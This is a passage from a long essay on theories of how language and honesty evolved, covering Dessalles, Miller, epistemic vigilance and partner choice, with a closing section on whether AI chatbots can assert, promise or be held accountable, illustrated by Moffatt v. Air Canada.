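But nobody knows when weapons began to have this effect. The theory also assumes that people who notice odd football results are good at noticing murder plots, which is far from obvious, since they might simply like football. Dessalles suggests looking at how societies reacted when poison made secret killing easier, and at how people change their friendships when the law no longer protects them. Either study would test whether danger makes people value informed friends, though neither could show that language began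 this way.

### Why doesn't everyone leave it to the best talkers?

Almost everyone talks, even though we would expect most people to give up if talk is a competition. Dessalles, in *Generalised signalling*, noted that standard theories of costly signals predict that only the best performers will take part. Few people with weak voices sing opera in public, for example. Similarly, if everyone could befriend the most interesting person, less interesting people would gain nothing by talking. Something like this happens on Twitter, where a few users have millions of followers and most have hardly any.

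Dessalles's solution is that friends have to spend time together, which limits how many friends anyone can have. The most interesting people therefore choose each other, the next most interesting do the same, and so on down. Even a dull person can then gain a slightly less dull friend by talking a little better. In two models that Dessalles published in 2014, everyone signalled when relationships had to be mutual, but individuals of low quality stopped signalling when relationships could be one-sided.

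In the 2020 version of the mutual model, let *q* be a person's quality (here, how well informed they are), *s*(*q*) the strength of the signal they send, *P*(*q*) the value of having a friend of that quality, and *C* a measure of how costly signals are. At equilibrium, the signal rises with quality at the rate

*s*′(*q*) = *qP*′(*q*)/*C*.

If *P*(*q*) = *q* and *C* = 1, then *s* = *q*²/2. This formula fits the case where sending a signal of strength *s* lowers the sender's payoff by *s*/*q*, so the same signal is harder for a less informed person. Someone of quality 0.4 sends a signal of 0.08, which lowers their payoff by 0.2, and gets a friend worth 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. To pass for someone of quality 0.8, the same person would have to send a signal of 0.32. That would lower their payoff by 0.8, cancelling the benefit of a friend worth 0.8. So everyone gains by signalling their true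 quality, and exaggerating it would not increase that gain.

Friends tend to resemble each other in age, education and the prestige of their jobs, as the model predicts. Dessalles admits that this could be because similar people meet more often.

With this model, Dessalles also dropped the idea of status as a payment. He now calls the 1998 version "a non-starter", because it can't explain why ordinary talkers bother. In the new model, speakers want friends, and a person has high status only in the sense that many people would like to be that person's friend. This explains talk among acquaintances better, but it makes help for strangers harder to explain, because someone who gives directions to a passing traveller won't gain a friend.

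### Talk as courtship

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also sees talk as a display, but for potential mates. *The functions of language* calls this the "Scheherazade effect" and says that Miller supported it with sex differences in vocabulary size and style of speech. In Miller's account, men talked to show off their intelligence, and women evolved language too, to judge men's talk and keep a partner interested.

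Like Dessalles, Miller can explain why people compete to speak and why the topic needn't matter. But courtship is a poor explanation for language in small children, as Fitch argued. Dessalles adds that men and women speak about equally often and don't mainly address each other. Miller's account also gives speakers little reason to tell the truth. Scheherazade, the storyteller of the *Arabian Nights*, kept a king from executing her by telling him tales, and she didn't need to have witnessed the events in them or even believe they happened.

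### Does the reward go to the truth?

According to Jordan's (2007) review of Dessalles's book *Why We Talk*, the theory is that people gain status by pointing out information that is both salient and correct. The theory gives a good reason why the information should be salient, but a weaker one why it should be correct, because an invented story can be just as surprising as a true one.

There is also little direct evidence that relevant talk raises anyone's status. Dessalles mentions that group members prefer to address their leader, that people give more weight to information from high-status sources, and that tribal chiefs are often gifted speakers. But all of this could happen because status makes people listen. For example, a quarrel between a husband and wife becomes news if they are a king and queen. Dessalles acknowledged in 1998 that researchers had hardly studied the connection between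 status and relevance. A good test would be to give some members of a new group surprising things to report and see whether the others chose them as friends.

The philosopher Edouard Machery had a broader objection. In *Do we talk to be relevant?*, part of a 2010 symposium on the book in *Biology and Philosophy*, he argued that the theory accounts poorly for several important aspects of communication. Instructions, requests and promises are plausible examples. They make up much of what people say, but "Pass me the knife" doesn't show off what the speaker knows. Dessalles treats such practical talk separately, and it made up only 11% of his excerpts, but those came from family meals, where practical talk may be less common than at work.

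The main question for honesty is whether listeners can tell an invented story from a real one. As the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi noted, "It is easy to lie with words." In the friendship model, exaggeration isn't worthwhile because a badly informed person finds it harder to send a strong signal. This holds for real news, which takes time and attention to find, but anyone can easily make news up. The model therefore works for speech only if listeners catch most inventions.

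Dessalles thinks listeners can detect lies, because it is very difficult to lie and remain consistent. But the difficulty depends on how many details the lie contains. Suppose that each detail of a false story has a 10% chance of contradicting something a listener knows. Listeners would catch a story with ten such details about 65% of the time, but one with two details only 19% of the time. A short lie such as "I saw him take the meat" is therefore much safer than a long invented adventure. The listener's other check, playing down the surprise, doesn't test whether a story is true. For example, the person who said that New Yorkers talk like the Loud Family wasn't denying that the family was loud.

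Listeners may also care more about a good story than a true one. In Dessalles's sample of family talk, only one story was fictional, a description of a cartoon. This suggests that people expect anecdotes to be true, but a recording can't show how many speakers were exaggerating. A slightly embellished story attracts more attention than the plain facts and rarely contradicts anything the listeners know.

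The danger is greater when the speaker wants something other than admiration. A man who falsely accuses a rival of theft may be willing to look a little less alert if the lie gets rid of the rival. Dessalles expects people to find such news relevant, since theft is unusual and undesirable. If the accusation fits everything the listeners already know, they can judge it only by what they know about the accuser.

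## How much do listeners check what they hear?

Listeners who know that an accuser has lied before can refuse to believe him. This doesn't require kinship, ritual or friendship, so perhaps language never needed a foundation of trust as long as listeners could decide whom to believe.

Knight's chimpanzees could withhold trust too, and their communication ended because they withheld it from everyone. The outcome changes if listeners can pick out some of the liars. In the earlier example, a listener gained 2 from a true call and lost 6 from a false one, so listening was worthwhile only if more than 75% of calls were true. Suppose that listeners now use what they know about each caller, and so believe 90% of true calls but only 20% of false ones. If a fraction *p* of calls are true, the average result of listening is

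0.9 × 2*p* − 0.2 × 6(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1.2,

which is above zero if *p* is more than 0.4. Senders' results change as well. A true call brings the sender 1 if the listener believes it, or 0.9 on average, while a lie brings 3 but works only one time in five, for an average of 0.6. Honesty therefore spreads instead of dying out. But selective listening only lowers the threshold. If 10% of calls were true, even these listeners would do better to be deaf.

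### Checking the speaker and the message

Epistemic vigilance is the checking that listeners do on a message and its source before believing it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that language could not have lasted without it. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to affect the listener and does best to say whatever will achieve that, true or false. If listening left people worse off on average, they would stop. Since people still talk and listen, they must be adjusting their trust well enough for both sides to benefit. Sperber and colleagues conclude that vigilance must have evolved together with deliberate communication.

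That "must" is a little strong, because kinship, shared interests or fear of punishment could also keep enough talk honest for listeners to benefit. But each of these keeps people honest only in some relationships or on some subjects, and listeners who couldn't tell which ones would be easy to exploit in the rest.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of *blind* trust, and compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People pass within inches of strangers without fear, and can trust each other because they all keep track of where everyone is going. They mostly do this without noticing, but pay more attention when someone looks aggressive or distracted.

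A listener can check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the answer may depend on the subject. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. People also form general impressions quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. So people seem to look for signs of trustworthiness at once, though the signs may be worthless.

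A listener can also check the message. To understand a remark, people already have to call up related knowledge, so noticing a contradiction takes little extra effort. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt Lucy or change your mind about Gil, because almost nobody qualifies that young. A speaker who expects such doubts can give reasons. Sperber and colleagues think that human reasoning evolved mainly for this purpose, to persuade listeners who won't simply take a speaker's word and to help listeners judge the arguments. (Dessalles, as we saw, thinks that people who criticise a story are also after status.)

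### Partners who can leave

If disbelief is the only penalty, listeners have to catch a lot of lies. With a believed truth worth 1 to the speaker and a believed lie worth 3, honesty is better only if more than two thirds of lies fail, even when listeners believe every truth. Now suppose that a listener who catches a lie also leaves the speaker for a better partner, and that this loses the speaker *V*. If a lie fails with probability *x*, it brings 3(1 − *x*) − *Vx* on average, so honesty is better if

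*x* > 2/(3 + *V*).

Listeners need to catch only a quarter of lies if the partnership is worth 5, and only a tenth if it is worth 17.

Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, suggest how choosing partners could have made people honest. By honesty they mean following the community's rules, including telling the truth, even when it is against one's interests. Early humans had many chances to cooperate, and those who chose good partners did better. This favoured people who could judge whether a partner was competent and likely to share. Among the Martu of Australia, for example, the most generous hunters, rather than the most skilled, had the most hunting partners.

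Once people judged each other this way, everyone had a reason to look like a good partner. A calculating cheat could behave well only when it was useful, but would sometimes miscalculate, perhaps by wrongly thinking nobody was watching. Partners also consider motives, since someone who is generous for selfish reasons will stop when those reasons disappear. If partners read motives well enough, the best way to seem honest is to be honest. Heintz and colleagues think people came to judge their own behaviour as a wary partner would, and to want to think well of themselves.

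In some experiments, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Many participants lie, but usually not by much. In one study, only about 2.5% lied to get the maximum payment regardless of their roll. People also cheat more when they can excuse it to themselves, for instance as a misreading of the die.

This fits the hypothesis, but moral education could produce the same pattern. The hypothesis also has no mathematical model to show that honesty would spread. The vigilance it describes might favour people who lie only as much as others are likely to overlook. In a follow-up to one of the die experiments, 61% of observers would not have detected the partial lying.

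*Expression unleashed* (Heintz and Scott-Phillips, 2023) uses partner choice to explain why people can talk about anything. Other animals' communication is on a "leash" because it lasts only on subjects where both sides benefit on average. Bees tell each other about flowers and little else. Predators avoid butterflies with a poisonous species' markings, even though some are harmless mimics, but they would stop if the mimics became too common. Human speech has no such limit, and people talk even about past and future events for which they can't show evidence. Heintz and Scott-Phillips argue that where people choose their partners, listeners do well to start by assuming that a speaker is cooperative, and speakers do well to use this assumption.

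Partner choice could have this effect because a partner can leave over a lie about any subject. This would fill a gap in Tomasello's interdependence hypothesis, under which hunting partners have little reason to be honest about rivals and lovers. A liar has more to lose if the partner can find someone else to hunt with.

Liars can look for new partners too, so partner choice works much better if people also gossip. In a small band, there may be hardly anyone else to choose. Many animals choose their mates but have no language, so the partner-choice explanation depends on showing how human partner choice was different.

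### Can people spot a liar?

People are bad at telling whether someone is lying from how they look and sound. In a large 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mascaro and Morin write in *Gullible's travel* (2014) that no simple sign, such as shifting eyes or blushing, reliably gives a liar away, and that people do poorly even with liars they know well. Sperber and colleagues add that training doesn't make the task easy and that even three-year-olds can lie without giving themselves away.

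In the chimpanzee example, listeners with this level of skill would believe 54% of true calls and 46% of false ones. Listening would be worthwhile if more than 72% of calls were true, barely below the 75% needed without this skill. A lie would bring the sender 1.38 on average and the truth only 0.54, so an ability this weak could not have kept early speakers honest.

Defenders of vigilance can reply that these experiments remove most of what listeners normally use to check a claim. Outside the laboratory, people can compare it with what they know, ask someone else, or wait to see whether it proves true. Heintz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who met and talked before a prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance. Still, if vigilance protects listeners, it must rely mainly on what they know about the speaker and the subject, since they can tell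 so little from faces.

### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people believe what they hear by default and don't normally look for lies. He considers this sensible because most lies come from a few people.

American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, according to studies cited by Mascaro and Morin, including one Levine co-wrote. People may not admit to all their lies, but the number they report is small compared with everything they say. If 5% of statements are lies, a listener who believes everything will be right 95% of the time, while one who judges each statement by the speaker's manner will be right about 54%.

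It also matters who tells the lies. Suppose 100 people tell 160 lies a day between them, and ten of them tell 100 of those lies. The other ninety then average two thirds of a lie each a day. A listener would gain more by finding out who the ten are than by checking every sentence.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further, arguing that people automatically accept a statement before they can reject it. Participants in one of his experiments read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then learned whether each was true or false. When something distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false sentences as true. But they had no reason to care whether these sentences were true. Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance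 disappeared.

Levine's view also assumes that lies are rare. In a population that believed everything, liars would do very well and lies would not stay rare. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to criticism from Kourken Michaelian, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on their guard. This is hard to test by counting lies today, because we would expect mostly honest talk whether vigilance or something else kept people honest.

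Default belief and vigilance can coexist if people check only when they have a reason to. Suppose that one statement in twenty is false, that checking takes effort worth 0.1, and that a check exposes half of all lies. If a listener would lose *L* by believing a lie, checking is worthwhile only if

0.05 × 0.5 × *L* > 0.1,

which means that *L* must be above 4. The listener should let small talk pass but check a claim that could lose her 6. If the speaker has an obvious motive to lie, and the chance of a lie is 30%, she should check anything that could lose her more than about 0.7.

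Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise such situations if they weren't already vigilant. That is a good objection to the idea that vigilance switches off completely. But a listener can notice a motive to deceive or a contradiction without investigating every remark, just as people in a crowd can notice someone stumbling without watching everyone closely. If Levine's default allows for this much attention, the two sides disagree mainly about how easily people become suspicious.

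We should expect both lying and checking to persist. If everyone were honest, people who never checked would save effort and do better than those who did, until so few people checked that liars benefited again.

### What young children believe

Children are selective about whom they believe from an early age, but they are slow to recognise a liar. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by two they often correct statements they think are false. Mascaro and Sperber found in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (2009) that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind informant over a mean one.

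The same study found that three-year-olds kept believing a single informant even after hearing that he always lied, but four-year-olds did not. Four-year-olds still believed an informant after hearing that he didn't want to help them, and only five-year-olds distrusted him.

Experience does little to teach three-year-olds to distrust an adult who misleads them. Mascaro and Morin describe a game in which a "tricky" adult pointed to the wrong bowl ten times in a row, and the youngest children never learned to look under the other one. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) found in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* that three-year-olds kept believing an adult who told them the wrong place to look for a sticker. When she marked the wrong place with an arrow instead, they quickly learned to look elsewhere.

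The children may not have distrusted the arrow, however. Mascaro and Sperber (2019), in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, had a "mean" puppet put a paper marker on an empty box in each of ten rounds while 25 three- and four-year-olds looked for a pompom. The children chose the marked box 62% of the time at first, but only 16% of the time in the last two rounds. Then a "nice" puppet took over, and they chose its marked box only 20% of the time, though they should have followed it if they had merely learned to distrust the mean puppet. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that the children had kept trusting the mean puppet and decided that the marker meant "empty". The children could also simply have got into the habit of avoiding marked boxes.

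Young children's trust doesn't seem to come from an inability to understand lies. *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars* (Mascaro, Morin and Sperber, 2016) reports that three-year-olds could hide information and tell lies in simple settings, but tended to be honest once they had a chance to inform someone. Many three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek even announce where they are going to hide.

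Children may also believe less of what they are told than they appear to. *The Quest for Truth* reports that many children who had tested an adult's surprising claim and knew it was false still agreed with it, 43% with one kind of experimenter and 29% with another.

Mascaro and Morin suggest in *Epistemology for Beginners* that children become more suspicious at around five because they spend more time with other children. Playmates are more likely to deceive a child than parents and other carers, who seldom do so harmfully, and children can choose their playmates but not their carers. The title of a study of a San people in Namibia, *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, suggests that children can be suspicious without having practised lying.

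### Did trust have to come first?

Vervet monkeys ignore a caller who has raised too many false alarms. Sperber and colleagues caution that the monkeys may be treating the calls as noise rather than understanding a message and rejecting it. Either way, the simplest form of withholding trust is probably much older than language, so our ancestors must have needed more than that.

Vigilance also can't explain how words get their meanings. If someone points to an unfamiliar flower and says, "Look at this gorgeous sobralia", a child can only learn the word by assuming that the speaker is truthful. If people said "leopard" as often when no leopard was there as when one was, nobody could learn what the word meant, and listeners would have no claim about leopards to check. So honest use had to be fairly common before this kind of checking could begin.

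Knight is therefore right that words depend on some earlier source of honesty. But that honesty didn't have to extend across a whole community, as Knight believes ritual trust did. As the kinship and interdependence hypotheses suggest, a few relatives or foraging partners could have given the first words their meanings. Listeners who could tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones could then have used those words with people they trusted less.

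A traveller who asks a stranger for directions can reasonably believe the answer by default. The stranger has no obvious reason to lie, and a wrong answer usually means only a longer walk. If Heintz and colleagues are right, the stranger also has a reason to answer honestly even though the two will never meet again, because he wants to keep seeing himself as someone others could trust.

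## Can the rival explanations be tested or combined?

Language, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once, so biologists can't compare separate cases as they can with eyes and wings, which evolved several times. Researchers who want to choose between the explanations have instead drawn up lists of what a good theory should explain. The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2012) admits that such standards "fall short of full empirical testability", but thinks a theory that meets them is more than a story.

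### What a good theory should explain

In *Selective scenarios for the emergence of natural language* (2006), the biologists Szabolcs Számadó and Eörs Szathmáry used four questions to assess eleven theories. Did the first speakers and listeners have a shared interest in honesty? Could they connect the first words to things around them, for example by pointing? Did they have a reason to talk about kinds of things, and not only about what was happening at that moment? Why did no other species evolve language?

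The theories that language began with hunting or toolmaking did best, failing only to explain why other species lack language. Hunters want to understand each other, and they can point to an antelope while naming it. The gossip theory did worse, partly because its suggested first words include "faithful" and "philander", which nobody can point to. Knight's ritual theory passed only on honesty, and Dessalles's early status theory only on general talk. None of these theories explained why only humans have language. African wild dogs coordinate their hunts without words, and chimpanzees have alliances and quarrels they could gossip about.

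Számadó and Szathmáry's scoring of the theories is open to dispute. They say that the status theory and Miller's courtship theory both assume general talk without giving a context for it, yet they passed one theory on that question and failed the other.

Laland kept all four questions and took two more from the linguist Derek Bickerton: why speakers would give information away, and what anyone could usefully say with only ten words. He also added his own question of why people have to learn their signals when apes are born with most of theirs. Learning is worthwhile when the things people talk about change too fast for genes to keep up. Laland thinks only people's own tools and techniques changed that fast.

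Laland judges that his own theory, that language began as a way to teach relatives, passes all seven tests and that no other published theory does. He explains why only humans have language by saying that only humans taught each other extensively, so he also has to explain why only humans did that. Dessalles sees a general problem, because humans differ from apes in so many ways that it is easy to pick one difference and say it led to language.

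### Dessalles's scorecard

Dessalles's own list, from 2020, starts from how people talk today. He checked nine explanations against ten facts:

- speakers must gain something by speaking
- language takes a lot of time and brainpower
- many topics are trivial
- people compete to talk
- adults know tens of thousands of words
- people talk to almost anyone
- nearly everyone talks
- men and women talk about equally
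- conversation is mostly about unusual things
- small children point out unexpected things before they can speak

Dessalles gave an explanation a plus if it predicts a fact, a minus if it predicts the opposite, and a zero if it is only consistent with the fact. The table counts these marks. The last column, which is not part of his scorecard, counts only the minuses for facts that seem to apply to the first speakers as well.

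| Explanation | Plus | Zero | Minus | Minuses for the first speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the group | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Kin selection | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Manipulating others | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Better thinking | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Social bonding | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Courtship | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Display to attract friends | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

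Dessalles's own kind of theory scores best, but he chose the facts used to judge it and had spent years studying them. He then dealt with its remaining minus and zero by adding the limit on friends' time and the danger from weapons. The finished theory fits all ten facts partly because he built it to fit them.

The list omits honesty, so a theory could get a perfect score without explaining why anyone believes what they hear. Ritual, the punishment of liars and epistemic vigilance don't have rows of their own either. The scorecard is useful for asking why people talk so much, but not for deciding which explanation of trust is best.

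### How language began and why it lasts

Only three of the ten facts seem to apply to the first speakers. They must have gained something by speaking, the gain must have been worth the effort, and they probably pointed before they had words. Nobody knows whether they chatted about trifles or competed to be heard.

If we count only those three facts, kin selection loses all four of its minuses, which concern trivial topics, competition to talk, large vocabularies and mixed audiences. Coordination goes from six minuses to one. Dessalles's theory still leads kin selection by three pluses to two, but only because it predicts children's pointing.

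Laland's tests favour teaching more clearly, since a teacher can act out the first few words and use them at once. But Dessalles also has a reasonable account of this stage. He suggests that early speakers reported only events that listeners could check almost at once, and that the ability to argue logically evolved later, at first as a protection against lies. Számadó and Szathmáry likewise accept that easily checked signals can be honest, even between speakers with conflicting interests.

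Which explanation is better depends heavily on the question. The idea that families shared useful words doesn't explain why adults tell strangers about football, and the idea that people speak to impress friends doesn't explain how the first words got their meanings. These two questions may well have different answers.

### Putting the explanations in order

Dessalles is wary of combining explanations, and argues that anyone who says several forces produced language together should explain why none was enough alone. One possible answer is that the forces acted at different times, and the later ones depended on language that the earlier ones had produced. Dessalles himself combines social bonding and display, but treats the need for alert friends as the main force.

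Laland proposes such an order, in which people first taught within their families and then taught more distant relatives, especially for hunts in which everyone had a role. With a richer language they could then trade, gossip and teach rules, and groups could agree to punish rule-breakers. At that point people could no longer count on each other's honesty, so listeners had to be vigilant.

This order could resolve a puzzle that Bickerton and Szathmáry described in 2011 and that *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* (2022) quotes. Language seems to depend on trust, but most explanations of human cooperation rely on shared rules and punishment, which seem to depend on language. Bickerton and Szathmáry concluded that language and cooperation must have evolved together. The puzzle would be unsolvable only if each had to appear fully formed. A mother can teach her child to dig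 without any rules, and a small vocabulary might be enough to agree on a simple rule later.

The 2022 paper proposes a different solution, a model in which a drying climate isolated groups of apes in East Africa and females in some groups came to prefer males who contributed to the group. Contributors then had more offspring within their group, and their group displaced its neighbours. This model avoids the usual objection to explanations based on the good of the group, but it is a thought experiment and depends on groups having stayed largely separate.

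Combining explanations also adds more ways to be wrong. If an account has four stages, each with an independent 70% chance of being right, the whole account has only a 24% chance. Each stage also has to make sense by itself. As Dessalles points out, evolution doesn't prepare for the future, so a simple early language must have been useful to the people who spoke it. The account must then explain what changed to make a richer language worthwhile.

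### From gesture to gossip

Ronald Planer and Kim Sterelny try to do this in their book *From Signal to Symbol*. According to LaCroix's (2023) *Review of Ronald J. Planer and Kim Sterelny's From Signal to Symbol*, they set themselves eight rules. An account should start from abilities that great apes demonstrably have, proceed by small steps, give each step an advantage, and have implications that researchers can test against the historical record. It should also explain honesty, the wide range of things people can say, and why only humans have language.

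In their account, our ancestors had a simple language of gestures at least 1.7 million years ago and a richer one by about 600,000 years ago. They gradually came to rely more on their voices and had fully modern language by about 150,000 years ago.

In *The Firelight Niche*, Planer and Sterelny argue that the move to speech depended on fire. They cite an estimate that *Homo erectus* would have had to spend nine hours a day eating if all its food was raw and unprocessed, and they calculate that cooking would have cut this to less than three. A fire also added about four hours of light in the tropics. There was little to do in that time except socialise, and gestures are hard to see in dim light. Planer and Sterelny think people had already gained control of their voices by laughing and by singing without words.

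This part of the account can be tested against fossils. If fire encouraged speech, our ancestors' bodies should show signs of speech at around the time they learned to control fire. A site in Israel has evidence of controlled fire from nearly 790,000 years ago. Spanish fossils of *Homo heidelbergensis*, which Planer and Sterelny take to be the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals, have an essentially modern hyoid (a bone that supports the larynx) and ears suited to hearing speech. The fit is encouraging, although these fossils were already known when Planer and Sterelny made their case.

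Sterelny (2016), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and the Origins of Language*, argues that the move to modern language depended on a change in how people cooperated. In his account, early hunters killed large animals together and divided the meat on the spot, so they had to coordinate but didn't have to remember debts. Later hunters had bows and fast javelins, so they could split into small parties, and people repaid each other days later with different goods. As Sterelny asks, "How many fish next week is today's duck worth?" To settle such questions, and to warn each other about people who didn't repay, they had to be able to describe absent people, past deeds and obligations.

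In Sterelny's account, gossip about people's reputations could not have kept the first words honest, but it could have become both possible and necessary later, once partners spent their days apart. The account also fits Layton's suggestion that animals need more signals when they are less sure of each other.

### Early or late?

These accounts imply different dates for the origin of language. If it began with teaching, the first words could be as old as systematic toolmaking, which began around two million years ago. If it began between foraging partners, Tomasello's account would place it several hundred thousand years ago. Knight's ritual theory points to roughly the period of the African ochre, within the last 300,000 years. Dessalles's theory gives no date to test, because he says nobody knows when weapons made it safe to kill by surprise, though he suspects it was early.

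In 2013, Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson suggested that the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals already had language, which would make language at least about half a million years old. If they are right, language came long before the delayed exchanges that Sterelny describes, and something other than gossip about debts must have kept speakers honest for most of its history.

Sterelny agrees that this ancestor needed more than ape signals, but thinks it had only a small vocabulary and little grammar. Its tools changed very slowly, and it left no ornaments or signs of ritual burial. Groups that struggled to preserve a new technique would also have struggled to preserve a large vocabulary. The peoples of Nepal, for example, have used about a thousand plant species in their medicines, and a small group easily loses such names because people rarely need most of them. Sterelny therefore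 thinks modern language began within roughly the last 200,000 years.

This is a better argument against a large vocabulary than against language. People use the words for "fire" and "mother" every day, so even a tiny group could pass them on. The fossils can't settle the matter either, because a modern throat might have evolved for singing, and people could have had a rich language of gestures before they could speak. Part of the disagreement is over how much a communication system must be able to do before it counts as language.

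Genetic evidence gives a latest date for the origin of the human capacity for language. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, draw on DNA studies suggesting that the human population first divided about 135,000 years ago. All the descendants of both branches can learn language, so the ability probably existed before the split. Shigeru Miyagawa told MIT News that it must have been present "by then, or before".

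If this is right, a mutation 50,000 years ago came too late to give everyone language. The argument assumes that the ability didn't spread between populations after they separated, though they could have met and had children together. The argument also doesn't show which of the other dates is right, since two million, half a million and 200,000 years ago are all before the split.

Miyagawa and colleagues also propose that language triggered the spread of modern behaviour about 100,000 years ago. They accept the view that only *Homo sapiens* left signs of symbolic thought, but Sterelny reports that Neanderthals used ochre, made a little jewellery and had some funeral practices. He adds that signs of modern behaviour in Africa appeared and disappeared over a long period, which doesn't look like the effect of a single trigger.

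### What nobody can find out

New fossils, tools or DNA could change any of these dates, as Sterelny acknowledges. But no kind of evidence now available can show what the first words were or whether they were true. We can't tell from a stone tool whether its maker learned from a mother or an unrelated partner, so we can't tell whether kinship or interdependence came first. We also can't tell from ochre whether women used it in a sex strike, or from a wound whether fear of weapons changed how people chose their friends. Whatever the first speakers did to liars would have left no trace.

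Számadó and Szathmáry recommend simulating the different scenarios, perhaps with robots, and LaCroix criticises Planer and Sterelny for dismissing simple signalling models too quickly. Simulations can show that an explanation fails on its own assumptions, as Dessalles found when he tried to simulate people swapping information. But kinship, interdependence, gossip and punishment can all keep signals honest in suitable models, and a model can't show which of those conditions our ancestors lived in.

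## Does an AI speaker have anything to lose by misleading people?

We can't observe what kept the first human speakers honest, but we can examine which of the explanations apply to AI speakers. An AI speaker is a system that converses with people using a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text). The traveller who once asked a stranger for directions may now ask one of these systems. Several of the explanations depend on what a liar could lose, such as a relative's welfare, a place in a group or a good reputation.

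It isn't obvious who would lose these things when the speaker is an AI. The model is a set of numbers, and many copies of it can run at once. A conversation is one use of the model and normally doesn't change those numbers. The company behind them has money, staff and a name. It may be the company that trained the model or another business, such as an airline, that uses the model to talk to customers.

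### Relatives, recruits and reputations

A model has no genes, so its relatedness to every user is zero. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a lie between unrelated people whenever the liar gains anything by it. The rule is about natural selection, so it doesn't predict that a model will lie, but it does mean that kinship gives users no protection.

Making entry difficult doesn't help much either. An initiation keeps cheats out because it is worthwhile only for people who expect to stay. Training a model is expensive, but the company pays for it, and the model doesn't choose to join anything. The expense might screen companies instead, since a company is unlikely to spend that much on a model just to cheat customers for a month. But a business that rents someone else's model avoids most of that expense.

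An AI speaker could more plausibly lose its reputation. A user who catches a false answer can stop believing the chatbot, but the next conversation usually starts with no record of the lie. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* does describe "stateful" agents on social media that take notes to remember people, though they sometimes forget to. An agent with a lasting name and a public history could have a reputation much as a neighbour does. But for most AI speakers, the reputation belongs to the company, which hopes to deal with the same users for years and so has a reason to avoid being caught misleading them.

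### Can an AI assert or promise?

Some philosophers think that a speaker nobody can hold to account isn't asserting anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They argue that a model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, and that a model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first but still fails the second. People can, however, use an AI to make proxy assertions, in which a human is the real speaker.

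Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think we should take seriously the idea that today's chatbots assert things, though they also find the objections weighty. One reason to agree is that chatbots answer questions in plain statements, which people act on and sometimes dispute. The sanction requirement also seems to exclude some human assertions. A stranger who tells a traveller that the station is on the left has surely asserted it, even though the traveller will never see him again and can't punish him for a wrong answer. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the stranger is at least the kind of speaker who can be sanctioned, but it is harder to say what would count as a sanction for a model.

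Mallory (2023) takes a third view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but users treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. People can still learn about the world this way, which Mallory connects to how they learn from scientific instruments. A thermometer asserts nothing and has nothing to lose, yet people rely on it because somebody built and tested it. That seems a reasonable model for trusting an AI speaker too, though a thermometer is much easier to test than something that can produce any sentence.

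Promises are harder for an AI than assertions, because a speaker has to be around later to keep a promise. If an airline's chatbot promises to pay a refund next month, the conversation will have ended by then and the company may have replaced the model, so only the airline can pay the refund.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

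In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees.

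DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar German case. A chatbot on two doctors' website falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and an appeal court in Hamm held the doctors responsible, regardless of the chatbot's training data. The court allowed a further appeal. A 2025 California law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

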